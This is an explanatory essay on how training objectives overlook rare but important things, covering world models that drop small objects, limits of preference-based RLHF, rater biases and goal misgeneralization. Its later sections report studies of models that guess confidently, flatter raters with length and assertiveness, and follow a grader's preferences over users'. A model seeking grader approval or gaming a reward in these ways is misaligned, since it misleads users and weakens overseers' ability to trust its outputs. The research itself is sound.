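Suppose a report names a witness on page 2 and again on page 50. A capable model might give the name on page 50 a probability of 90% if it has the whole report, but 1% if it has only the few pages before it. The gain is the natural log of the ratio of these probabilities, ln(90), or about 4.5. For the word "the" on the same page, the two probabilities are almost equal, so the gain is close to zero. The method counts a token as key if its gain is high and the model can predict it reasonably well from the full text.

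The researchers' measure, LongPPL, is perplexity calculated over key tokens only. Its correlation with scores on tests of long-document understanding was as strong as −0.96, where −1 would mean that lower perplexity always went with proportionally higher scores. Ordinary perplexity predicted the scores much less well. The token-by-token losses therefore contained information about what models could do that was lost in the plain average.

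However, a token counts as "key" here if it depends on distant text, whether or not anyone cares about it. The name of a witness might decide a trial, but the name of a hotel mentioned twice in a travel diary would count just as much. A "not" that depends only on the previous sentence wouldn't count. LongPPL shows that an average can hide a specific ability, but not that it hides what matters most to people. Separately from measurement, developers can also use key tokens to guide training.

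### Facts that appear once

A model can still get some important words wrong after it has learned everything it could from its training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analysed facts with no pattern behind them, such as people's birthdays. They linked a model's errors to the singleton rate, the fraction of facts in the training data that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

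Facts seen once set the limit because their share of the data estimates how often a new question will concern a fact the data lacks. This holds even if the model remembers the facts seen once perfectly. The reasoning goes back to a method of Alan Turing and I. J. Good for estimating how much a sample has missed. Imagine a large collection of mentions of people's birthdays, drawn at random, and remove one mention at random. The chance that the same person appears nowhere else in the collection is the fraction of mentions whose person appears exactly once. A new question drawn in the same way is like the removed mention, so it concerns an unseen person about as often.

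When a model has to predict the birthday of a person it has never read about, the best it can do is give each day of the year a probability of 1/365. Its loss on the date is then ln(365), or about 5.9. If it put 99% on one random date and spread the rest evenly over the others, its expected loss would be about 10.5, so training discourages false confidence in the probabilities. But when the model has to write a date, it picks one, and that date is wrong 364 times out of 365.

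More careful prediction therefore doesn't prevent these errors, and they hardly affect the training loss. If birthdays make up one token in 100,000, predicting all of them perfectly would lower the average loss by less than 0.0001. Giving birthdays more weight in training would not help with people the training text never mentions. The loss on those dates is irreducible given the model's data, even though a person with the right document could look them up.

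The theorem applies to facts that can't be worked out from others, and to models whose probabilities match how often they are right. A model can avoid these errors by answering that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have discouraged this by using tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a guess never scores worse. This holds however much people care about a fact. A model is as prone to error about a patient's rare drug reaction as about the birthday of a minor official if each appears once in its training data. The facts most people want are probably written down more often than average, which would make such errors less common among important facts, but someone with an unusual disease needs facts that few texts contain.

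### People against models at predicting the next word

Small language models beat people at predicting the next word, but Gwern has remarked that people appear to predict the more important pieces of text better. If both are true, a lower average error doesn't guarantee better prediction of what matters, so average error is the wrong thing to minimize.

The first estimates of how well people predict text were poor. According to *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, the forum write-up of a study by Shlegeris and colleagues (2022), one estimate, made with a dubious method, put human perplexity at 12, equivalent to choosing among 12 equally likely words. OpenAI gave a figure of about 1 to 2 for people on LAMBADA, a set of passages where the task is to guess one word, compared with 3.0 for GPT-3. OpenAI cited no source for the human figure, which was probably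 an educated guess.

Shlegeris and colleagues compared people and models in two experiments. In the first, people read a passage of web text and guessed the next token. They were right about 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right about 49%. The share of correct first guesses doesn't measure how confident people were, so the second experiment estimated their perplexity.

Nobody can write down a probability for each of 50,000 possible tokens. Instead, the participants saw two candidates, the real next token and an alternative drawn from a language model, and judged how likely each was to be the real one. Let p(x) be the probability a person implicitly gives to the real token x. Since a person's probabilities for all possible tokens y must add up to 1,

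1/p(x) = Σ p(y)/p(x).

Each comparison gives one of the ratios on the right. If a model picks each alternative y with probability q(y), then dividing each ratio by q(y) and averaging over many comparisons gives an estimate of the whole sum. People only have to judge two tokens at a time, but they must state lopsided odds accurately, which few have practised.

In both experiments, people were consistently worse at predicting the next word than even relatively small models, including GPT-3 Ada, the smallest version of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold. These models are now years out of date. Some of their advantage probably comes from things that people have little reason to learn, such as how web pages lay out dates or where a tokenizer splits a long word.

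Shlegeris and colleagues didn't sort tokens by importance, so they did not test whether people predict the important ones better than models do. Their averages are compatible with Gwern's remark. Suppose one word in 100 is important, and a person gives it a probability of 90% while a model gives it 10%. On each of the other 99 words, the person gives the correct word only 80% as much probability as the model does. The person's average loss is then about 0.2 nats higher than the model's, even though the person predicted the important word much better.

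LAMBADA's target words require an understanding of the whole passage, but the dataset does not provide the missing measurement because people do well on it by construction. It includes only passages whose last word people guessed correctly after reading everything but could not guess from the final sentence alone. A set built from words that a model had predicted and people had missed would make the model look just as good.

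A fair test would have one group of readers rate how much an error in each word of a text would matter, before anyone knew which words were hard to predict. A second group and several models would then predict the same words. If Gwern is right, the models' lead over people should shrink, and perhaps reverse, as words become more important, even among words that are equally common and equally hard to guess. No published study appears to have run this test.

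## Why do agents' models of the world miss small objects that decide the outcome?

Some agents use a world model to choose their actions. In DreamerV3, the usual baseline for such agents, an encoder compresses each camera image or game frame into a short list of numbers, the latent state. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the agent's action. The agent then practises inside the model, which predicts the states and rewards that would follow its actions, and training makes actions with high predicted rewards more likely. Other agents use the model to compare several plans and carry out the one with the highest predicted total reward, or return.

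If the latent state doesn't record where the ball is, two plans that differ only in whether the paddle hits the ball get the same predicted return. The agent then has no reason to prefer the better one.

What the latent state records depends on the training loss, which for DreamerV3 is roughly

image loss + reward loss + loss on predicting the next state.

The image loss measures how much the decoder's copy of a frame differs from the original. For a colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels, it sums the errors on 12,288 numbers, very few of which belong to a small ball. The reward loss should help, since a model can't predict points in Pong without the ball. But it has only one term per frame, and nobody scores in most frames, so a model that leaves out the ball is usually still right to predict zero.

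### An old mismatch

Nathan Lambert and three colleagues named the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Developers train the model to predict accurately, without regard to reward, and then use it to collect reward, so a more accurate model doesn't necessarily give better control. In *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Wei, Lambert and colleagues surveyed proposed solutions and noted that a model's accuracy often didn't correlate with the quality of the actions chosen with it.

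*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, attributes the mismatch for images to the low weight that squared error gives small moving objects. The standard examples come from Atari games. In Breakout, for instance, the smallest version of *Drama* left out the ball.

DIAMOND, another world model from 2024, generates each frame with a diffusion model, and its developers argued that visual details matter in Atari. When Lu and colleagues reproduced it, the agent averaged 19.7 points in Pong, close to the maximum of 21. They then froze the finished world model and trained a new agent entirely inside it. In the real game, the new agent averaged −9.6. With STORM, another design, the average fell from 18.7 to −21, the worst possible score. For each of the four designs tested, agents trained inside frozen models did worse than the original agents in at least 22 of 26 Atari games.

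An agent can evidently play well with a bad model. One likely reason is that the original agent keeps playing the real game during training and the model keeps learning from the new frames, so the model only has to be right about situations close to the agent's current ones. To test this, Lu and colleagues froze the models partway through training while the agents went on learning. Two designs clearly got worse but another didn't, so this is only part of the explanation. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes the mismatch as often acceptable for a single task but critical when the environment changes. A missing ball should do the most damage when an agent has to rely on its model without further practice.

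### Where the predicted return goes wrong

The best evidence on which errors mislead a planner comes from *Events, Not Pixels* (Liu and Tang, 2026). Liu and Tang started a world model and the real game from the same moment and fed both the same 60 actions. A separate detector identified points and game endings from each pair of consecutive frames, which gave a predicted return for the model and a true return for the game. They then replaced some of the model's frames with the real ones and measured how much of the error in the return this removed. The table gives medians over 44 model-game pairs, with the same number of steps replaced in each row.

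| Steps replaced with real frames | Share of return error removed |
|---|---|
| Those around a point or a game ending | 70% |
| Random steps | 17% |
| Those with the largest squared pixel error | 15% |

Most of the error came from a few moments that didn't look wrong. Their pixel error was slightly lower than that of the other frames, and two measures designed to match human judgments of image similarity were no better than squared error at finding them. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, replacing an average of 2.8 of DIAMOND's 60 steps removed 69% of the error.

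The pattern held in 39 of the 44 combinations. In Boxing, one of the exceptions, DIAMOND predicted an average return of 6.67 when the true average was 2.31. According to the detector, most of the excess came from points that nobody had scored, so a model can invent decisive events as well as miss them.

Liu and Tang tested whether a model was missing events or only drawing them a few frames late, which would matter less. They used a simpler model that makes a single prediction for each frame and learns from squared error. On Freeway, it drew only 9% of the scoring events at the right step. Counting events drawn up to eight steps off raised this to just 15%, so most were missing altogether.

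A diffusion model trained on the same data showed 94% of Freeway's scoring events and cut the average error in the return from 0.60 to 0.15. Squared error rewards a blurred average of the possible outcomes, but the same diffusion network still showed 95% of the events when Liu and Tang trained it to make a single prediction under squared error. So in this game the improvement came from the network. This favours the weak claim, under which a more capable model can recover what a weaker one drops.

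The missing events also affected which plans looked best. In Pong, the simpler model ranked pairs of plans correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance, and the diffusion model did so 61% of the time.

Rare situations cause a related error even when the object is large and visible. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) describes a model of a game in which cars hit a ball. The model simulates the ball correctly during play, but a ball that nobody touches tends to roll off on its own. Play rarely stops, so the training data contains few balls at rest.

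### Filtering the image

Several recent designs are meant to keep the background from taking up most of the latent state. Researchers usually test them on the DeepMind Control Suite, where an agent controls simulated bodies and devices from camera images and can score up to 1,000. To make the test harder, they play video behind the body, so that irrelevant pixels keep changing.

In TaskSense, Islam and Huber filter the image before it reaches the encoder. A small network divides the frame into an 8 by 8 grid and sets how much of each cell to let through, based on the previous latent state. The model reconstructs only the filtered image, and a penalty on the total amount let through keeps the filter selective. That penalty alone would favour a blank image, so another network is trained to predict which action the agent took from how the encoded image changes between frames. This task, called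 inverse dynamics, forces the filter to keep whatever the agent's actions visibly change.

On six tasks with shuffled video frames in the background, TaskSense averaged 490 and DreamerV3 averaged 397. On plain backgrounds, TaskSense averaged 708 and DreamerV3 averaged 777. Islam and Huber overstate the plain-background results when they describe them as matching DreamerV3, because TaskSense scored only 474 at making a two-legged walker run, compared with DreamerV3's 724. When the task was to make a simulated cheetah run, TaskSense's filter kept the legs and suppressed the torso.

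### Doing without pixels

A more radical option is to stop reconstructing images. Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, removed the decoder and gave the latent state a matching task. From the current state and the actions that follow, the model has to pick out the real future frame from a batch of frames. It does this separately for each patch of the image, with the score

ln [ exp(match with the true patch) / Σ exp(match with the same patch in every frame of the batch) ],

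which training makes as large as possible. If the background is identical in every frame, a patch of background can't help to identify the right one, so there is nothing to gain from storing it. A patch that may or may not contain a ball can help. The score is still an average over patches, but a static background no longer contributes any reducible loss.

Li compared this model with the original Dreamer on three control tasks. On plain backgrounds, the two performed about equally. With natural video in the background, Li's model did much better on all three tasks, while Dreamer made little progress. The experiments were small, with three runs per task, and the baseline was an older architecture.

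*R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) also drops the decoder. Its loss makes each feature of the latent state match one feature of the encoded image while staying uncorrelated with the others, so that the state doesn't store the same information twice. The paper reports substantial gains over earlier methods on DMC-Subtle, a new benchmark in which the objects that matter are much smaller than usual. In one task, the target a robot arm has to reach is a third of its normal size. The paper also points out that many decoder-free models rely on randomly shifting the training images, which can push a small object out of the picture.

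### Reconstruction where it counts

*STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) keeps the decoder but limits what reconstruction can put into the latent state. The encoder processes the whole frame, and an attention module then selects parts of the result, on an 8 by 8 grid, to go into the latent state. A second path stores the rest of the image, and the model discards this path when the agent plans. The decoder uses both paths to redraw the frame, so it still draws the background, but mostly from information that the agent doesn't use to plan.

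Inverse dynamics and a contrastive signal train the attention, and the reconstruction loss can't influence it. The contrastive signal favours content that stays similar from one frame to the next. A variant also trains the attention to predict the reward.

The table shows average scores over six control tasks, then the scores on one of them, in which the agent swings a cup to catch a ball on a string. The background video either plays in order or has its frames shuffled.

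| Model | Six tasks, video in order | Six tasks, shuffled | Ball and cup, video in order | Ball and cup, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 165 | 247 | 118 | 23 |
| R2-Dreamer | 574 | 140 | 359 | 239 |
| StarWM | 437 | 472 | 114 | 98 |
| StarWM with reward | 538 | 542 | 304 | 303 |

On plain backgrounds, DreamerV3 averaged 826 and StarWM 794. StarWM therefore held up much better against video in general, but not when the outcome depended on the ball. The agent moves the cup directly, while the ball only swings behind it, so inverse dynamics does little to train the attention to follow the ball. The contrastive signal doesn't help either, because the ball keeps moving. Adding the reward roughly tripled the score. Zhang and colleagues count this as a recovery, but 304 is only about a third of the 948 StarWM scored on a plain background.

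A filter can even lose an object that ordinary reconstruction keeps. In another task, where a robot arm has to reach a fixed target, DreamerV3 scored 881 and StarWM 391 with video playing in order. The contrastive signal had picked out the video, which also changes little from one frame to the next, and the attention left out the target. Predicting the reward raised StarWM's score to 789, still below DreamerV3's. This is some reason for caution about Li's method, which also relies on contrast, although it performed well with natural video in Li's own tests.

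Zhang and colleagues also tested small objects directly by putting a large and a small shape on changing backgrounds and training a separate network to identify each shape from the latent state. With DreamerV3, the network identified the small shape 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With StarWM, it was right at least 99% of the time. So DreamerV3 had largely lost the small shape when it encoded the frame, before predicting anything.

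A model is more likely to miss a small object when something else competes for the model's capacity, as reverse water-filling would suggest. When the researchers halved the height and width of two simulated bodies on plain backgrounds, both StarWM and DreamerV3 scored about as well as before. But on shuffled video, StarWM's score for walking fell from about 850 to 350.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attention grid can be too coarse for tiny objects. Each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels of the frame, so a 2 by 2 pixel ball fills a sixteenth of a cell. They suggest a 16 by 16 grid, which would need more computation, but haven't tested whether it solves the problem.

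### Weights taken from the controller

A developer who already has a controller can find out which pixels it uses. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* does this by covering one patch of an image at a time and recording how much the controller's action changes. Each pixel gets a score ψ, the average change over all the patches that covered it, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The squared error on that pixel then counts with the weight

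w_low + (w_high − w_low)·ψ.

Unlike the others, this world model helps engineers check mathematically whether a fixed controller is safe. Given a vehicle's position and speed, for example, it generates the image the camera would show.

The weights alone were not enough in a task where a car has to climb a hill. A model trained with the weighted loss drew images with little pixel error, but the controller's actions on those images were off by an average of 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the researchers added a second loss that directly penalizes any change in the controller's action, the action error fell to 0.018 and the pixel error rose slightly. In a braking task, the second loss barely changed the action error. The ablation varied this second loss but not the weights, so it doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

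Weighting objects by how much covering them changes a controller's action also reproduces the controller's blind spots. If a braking controller doesn't react to pedestrians, covering one won't change its action, so the pedestrian gets a low weight.

### Value equivalence

If the model exists only to help choose actions, perhaps it shouldn't have to predict images at all. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, makes this idea precise. Reinforcement learning repeatedly revises its estimate of how good each state is. For a given way of acting, the revised value of a state s, called the Bellman update, is

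expected reward + γ × expected value of the next state,

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies (ways of acting) and value functions, if they give the same updates for all of them. Anything that doesn't affect the updates can be missing from the model.

Suppose that hitting the ball in Pong leads to a state worth 1 and missing it leads to a state worth −1, with no immediate reward and γ = 0.99. For an action that will hit the ball, the correct update is 0.99. A model that leaves out the ball can't distinguish a hit from a miss, so if they are equally common it predicts an update of 0. The error is 0.99 regardless of how many pixels the ball covers.

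Grimm argues that this principle explains the success of several earlier systems, including MuZero, which learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a model that predicts rewards and values instead of images. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) trained both the model and the policy on one objective, a lower bound on the expected return. Their algorithm performed about as well as earlier methods overall and better on some tasks that need a lot of exploration.

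Islam and Huber note that reward prediction alone is a much weaker training signal than reconstruction and often fails to give the model a rich enough representation of the image. DreamerV3 and most of its successors therefore combine reward prediction with another signal.

The more serious weakness is that a value-equivalent model can discard whatever doesn't affect the reward, which *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents as an advantage because the model can ignore everything unrelated to the task. A reconstruction loss gives even a neglected object a small positive weight, so a large enough model will eventually learn it, whereas value equivalence gives an object that never affects the reward a weight of exactly zero, however large the model is. Developers could require equivalence for more value functions, but only a fully accurate model would satisfy the requirement for every possible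 policy and value function. If they require less than that, someone has to decide which functions to include.

### Relevant to the task, relevant to people

These designs replace the number of pixels with another measure of what counts, such as what the agent can move, what the controller reacts to or what affects the reward. None of them uses the human importance wᵢ. Islam and Huber admit that they treat relevance to control and relevance to the task as the same thing. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can't tell from observation alone whether something predictable but uncontrollable matters, and that the reward supplies the missing information. The reward can supply it for the task but still leave out things that people value.

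In ball games such as Pong, the score and the spectators' interest both depend on the ball. A higher score therefore can't show whether a repaired model would keep something that people value but the reward omits.

The closest thing to a test is an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which the agent controlled one shape but could not affect a second, which stayed in place. There was no useful reward, so nothing in training marked the second shape as important. StarWM's latent state kept the second shape's colour throughout. It also accounted for about 80% of the variation in that shape's position when the background video frames were shuffled, but at most 13% when they played in order.

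## What happens when a reward model or a learned goal omits something people value?

An answer to a medical question has no built-in score, as an Atari game does, so developers of language models show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to many such choices. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can omit something people value, either because their choices don't reveal it or because the trained model acquires a goal that doesn't include it.

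### Wins without magnitudes

A choice between two answers shows which is better but not by how much. Suppose people compare two chatbots, A and B, on 100 prompts. On 99 of them, A's answer is slightly clearer, which is worth 1 unit. On the last, A recommends a fatal combination of drugs, which costs 1,000 units. A wins 99% of the comparisons, but its average advantage is

(99 × 1 − 1,000)/100 = −9.01,

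so B is better by 9.01 units per prompt. Counting wins gives the drug prompt 1% of the weight, although it accounts for 91% of what is at stake.

If the bad answer were worse by 10 units instead of 1,000, every comparison would come out the same way, but A would be better by 0.89 units per prompt. Nobody could distinguish the two cases using only the wins. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses this kind of ambiguity to prove that no training method based only on such choices can always find the model people would most prefer, however many choices are collected. The theorem covers every possible set of preferences, so it doesn't show how often these methods fail with people's actual preferences.

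Whitfill and Slocum also looked for such trade-offs in an ordinary training run. They used DPO, a method that trains a language model directly on people's choices without a separate reward model, and tracked the loss on 100 test examples. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples had a higher loss than before training. Training had improved results on some prompts at the expense of others, with no information about which ones mattered more.

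### What hesitation reveals

In practice, developers do extract magnitudes from choices, by assuming that people choose less consistently when two answers are close. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard one for this purpose, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. Fitting a reward model applies the formula in reverse, from the observed choices to the difference in reward.

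| Difference in reward | How often people choose the better answer |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.995% |
| 1,000 | practically always |

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that fitting the formula to one person's choices recovers that person's values, apart from a constant added to all of them, if the choices follow the formula and there are many for every pair. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) compares choices with direct numerical scores, assuming bell-shaped noise in both. As the number of judgments grows, the error shrinks at the same rate for both kinds.

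The method fails on the drug example because the differences in value vary too much in size. At a difference of 10 units, people would pick the worse answer about once in 22,000 comparisons, and at 1,000 units they never would, so no realistic amount of data could distinguish the two differences. If people were 200 times noisier, the fatal answer would lose 99.3% of the time, which is measurable. But the slightly clearer answers would then win only 50.1% of the time, and it would take roughly 640,000 comparisons to tell that from a coin toss.

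How consistently people prefer one answer to another may also have little to do with how much the difference matters to them. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. People are about equally consistent in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model gives both improvements about the same value. Most datasets also contain only one choice per pair of answers, which isn't enough to measure how consistent people would be.

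The formula also fails when people disagree. Gölz and colleagues measure each person's values on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiply the differences by a number β, which sets how consistently people choose. Suppose β is 5, four people in five prefer answer X by 0.2, and the fifth prefers answer Y by 1. Y is better by 0.04 on average, but X wins 59% of the comparisons, so a single reward model fitted to everyone's choices scores X higher. The fifth person's preference is five times as strong as anyone else's, but it moves that person's choices only about twice as far from 50%, because the curve relating preference strength to choice probability flattens.

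Gölz and colleagues proved that some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. For any method, there is a population in which the best possible policy would give people about β/2 times as much value on average as the policy the method picks, or about 2.5 times as much when β is 5. With RLHF, this ratio can grow exponentially with β when developers keep the trained model close to its pretrained version, as they usually do. With Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no rival would beat in most comparisons, the ratio stays at about β/2. All these figures are for worst-case populations, and ordinary ones may lose much less.

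### Asking how much

The direct remedy is to ask people how much better one answer is. Whitfill and Slocum had five people state how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse, across more than 25,000 pairs. This took an estimated 6–10% longer than simply choosing the better answer. In one pair with a high price, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just "#NAME?", apparently a spreadsheet error. In a pair with a price about 50 times lower, both answers were accurate and one was more formal and informative.

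Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model on the prices and another on the choices alone, and tested how well each predicted prices it had not trained on. The model trained on prices had 56% less squared error. Training on prices gave it an advantage in this test, but it would be unlikely to do so much better if the prices were mostly noise. They also report that language models trained with the prices scored higher on Arena-Hard, a test of how much people would like a model's answers.

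In theory, enough prices would always identify the best model if prices measure value. But no money changed hands in the study, and a rich person may offer more than a poor one for the same improvement. The researchers adjusted for differences in wealth by dividing each person's prices by their typical spread, which also erases any real difference in how much people have at stake.

*When Less Is More* (2025) shows that turning graded comparisons, such as "slightly better" and "much better", into wins and losses can give a more accurate ranking. Wins and losses may be enough if a developer only needs to know which of several answers is best. The drug example requires knowing how much better one answer is than another, because improving some answers makes others worse.

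### What raters overlook

A perfect record of people's judgments would still omit whatever they failed to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, such as news summaries and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A separate group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of information in the request lowered it much less.

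Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no estimated effect. Each occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts, and the statistical method (lasso regression) drops factors that improve the overall fit too little, so it may have dropped errors that people would strongly object to. The regression was in effect a small reward model, and it underweighted rare content for the same reason that larger ones do.

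In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers had more trouble spotting factual errors than refusals, scoring 0.64 and 0.94 respectively on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers suspected that raters use confidence as a shortcut when judging answers, so they generated new answers by giving the model hidden instructions to sound authoritative or uncertain. To estimate the true error rates, they carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

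The crowdworkers missed factual errors generally, and missed more in assertive answers. By the researchers' count, answers in the uncertain tone contained fewer factual errors than ordinary answers, partly because they were shorter, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, although this doesn't show which caused the other.

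A model trained on such ratings might learn to sound confident. Among responses rated equal in quality, those from Llama 2, which was trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, were more assertive than those from Command, which was not. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because the two models also differed in other ways.

Later work found similar tendencies in models that stand in for human raters. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models and language models acting as judges preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. Their miscalibration rate, which measures how far they depart from human preferences, was above 50% for vague answers and for answers full of jargon.

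Even a detailed checklist can give little weight to what an answer should leave out. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which graders scored answers against lists of criteria. Criteria about what an answer should contain carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers met more of them. Criteria about what an answer should leave out carried less than a tenth of the weight, and longer answers did not meet more of these. With such a checklist, an answer that adds one dangerous suggestion to ten useful ones could still get a high score.

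Removing a bias from a reward model can also remove something people want. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that weakened the link between length and reward. Both made the model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

People may be less biased than these results suggest. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined human choices and found that length, sentiment and politeness each had only a limited influence. People chose slightly longer answers. Even a slight bias can matter in training, because a model that writes longer answers is rewarded for the extra length on every prompt. Earlier research cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* found that RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data.

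Raters probably cared more about a false statement than about a bullet point, but the bullet point was easier to see. A reward model therefore gives most weight to qualities that people can judge quickly, whether or not they are the important ones.

### The coin at the end of the level

A correct reward doesn't guarantee that an agent acquires the intended goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* argues that when several goals would earn about the same reward in training, an agent is more likely to acquire one that is simple to represent and easy to compute from what it observes. By analogy, natural selection favours leaving descendants, but animals try to avoid pain, which their nerves signal directly. An animal that aimed to leave descendants would have to predict far into the future. In the terms used earlier, the two goals remove nearly the same loss,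 but avoiding pain, the proxy, needs less capacity.

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the hazards skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

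In training, an agent that headed for the right-hand wall collected every coin it would have collected by looking for coins. Ignoring the coin therefore never reduced its reward, so the coin's equivalent of pᵢ was zero and the agent had no incentive to learn to look for coins instead. This was true even though the coin mattered to the designers and the reward depended only on it.

Success rates can hide this kind of failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could have come from better skill at avoiding lava and monsters rather than from trying to collect coins. The failure is clearer in one recording, where the agent had run past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. An agent trained by a different method, ACE, went back for the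 coin in the same situation.

A little variety in training was enough to teach the agent the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training. The resulting agent pursued the coin even in parts of the level where it had never found one before. As with the cow and the grass, training separates two cues only if they sometimes appear separately.

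CoinRun is easy to repair because its designers knew to separate the coin from the end of the level, which they could do by moving the coin. If an agent's goal omits something that always accompanies success in training and that nobody has thought to vary, a developer may learn of the omission only after deployment, when one occurs without the other.

### Strategies that work everywhere

Variety may have a drawback, because it also strengthens any strategy that works in every environment, such as working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Suppose training multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.01 at every step where it applies, and this general strategy starts with a thousandth of the weight of a habit suited to one environment. After 1,000 steps in that environment, both have grown by the same factor, so the general strategy still has a thousandth of the habit's weight. If the steps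 are instead divided equally among ten environments, each with its own habit, every habit grows 2.7-fold and the general strategy grows about 21,000-fold, so it outweighs each habit by almost 8 to 1.

More careful models make a similar prediction. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, starts from the hypothesis that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, even a strategy that starts out very unlikely comes to dominate if the training is diverse enough. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a general framework for measuring which traits reinforcement learning makes more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

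Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that pursues a high score and a model that tries to help will usually do the same thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained each model on synthetic documents in which the grader preferred one thing and users or developers preferred another. The conflict was needed because a model that adopts a programming style after learning that its grader likes it may have inferred that users like it too. Among versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, the later ones followed the grader's preferences more.

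The effect may depend on the model or its training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

A model that aims at the grader's approval will neglect whatever the grader can't check. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. Reinforcement learning could help explain the gap, since a program can check a proof or run a test suite but can't easily judge whether a research question was worth asking. The gap could also arise without any difference in reward, because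 long, loosely defined tasks may simply be harder.

### Leaving one thing out

The harm from an omission depends on how hard the agent optimizes and on what it can trade away. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this for an agent that people reward for only some of the things they value.

Their model world has L attributes, such as the advertising revenue of a video site, the diversity of its content and the well-being of its community. People want more of every attribute, but increasing any of them uses up limited resources. The agent's reward is a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. Their first theorem is that if the agent's optimization settles at some state, every ignored attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the agent could score higher by giving up a little of it and using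 the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy.

Suppose three goods a, b and c share a budget of 12, and their true value is √a + √b + √c. The proxy is √a + √b, and the agent starts with a = 3, b = 3 and c = 6. The last column of the table shows the true value with natural logarithms in place of the square roots. The proxy changes in the same way, and the agent ends at the same allocation.

| a, b, c | Proxy | True value | True value with logarithms |
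|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 6 | 3.46 | 5.91 | 3.99 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 4.16 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 | 3.91 |
| 5.9, 5.9, 0.2 | 4.86 | 5.31 | 1.94 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 | no lower limit |

Optimizing the proxy helps at first because the starting point had too much of c. A developer who stopped checking at 4, 4, 4 would conclude that the proxy worked. Most of the damage comes later, as c falls from 2 to 0. Giving up the last 0.2 of c raises the proxy by 0.04 but lowers the true value by 0.41. The total loss is limited with square roots, but with logarithms the true value falls without limit as c approaches zero, as it might if c were breathable air.

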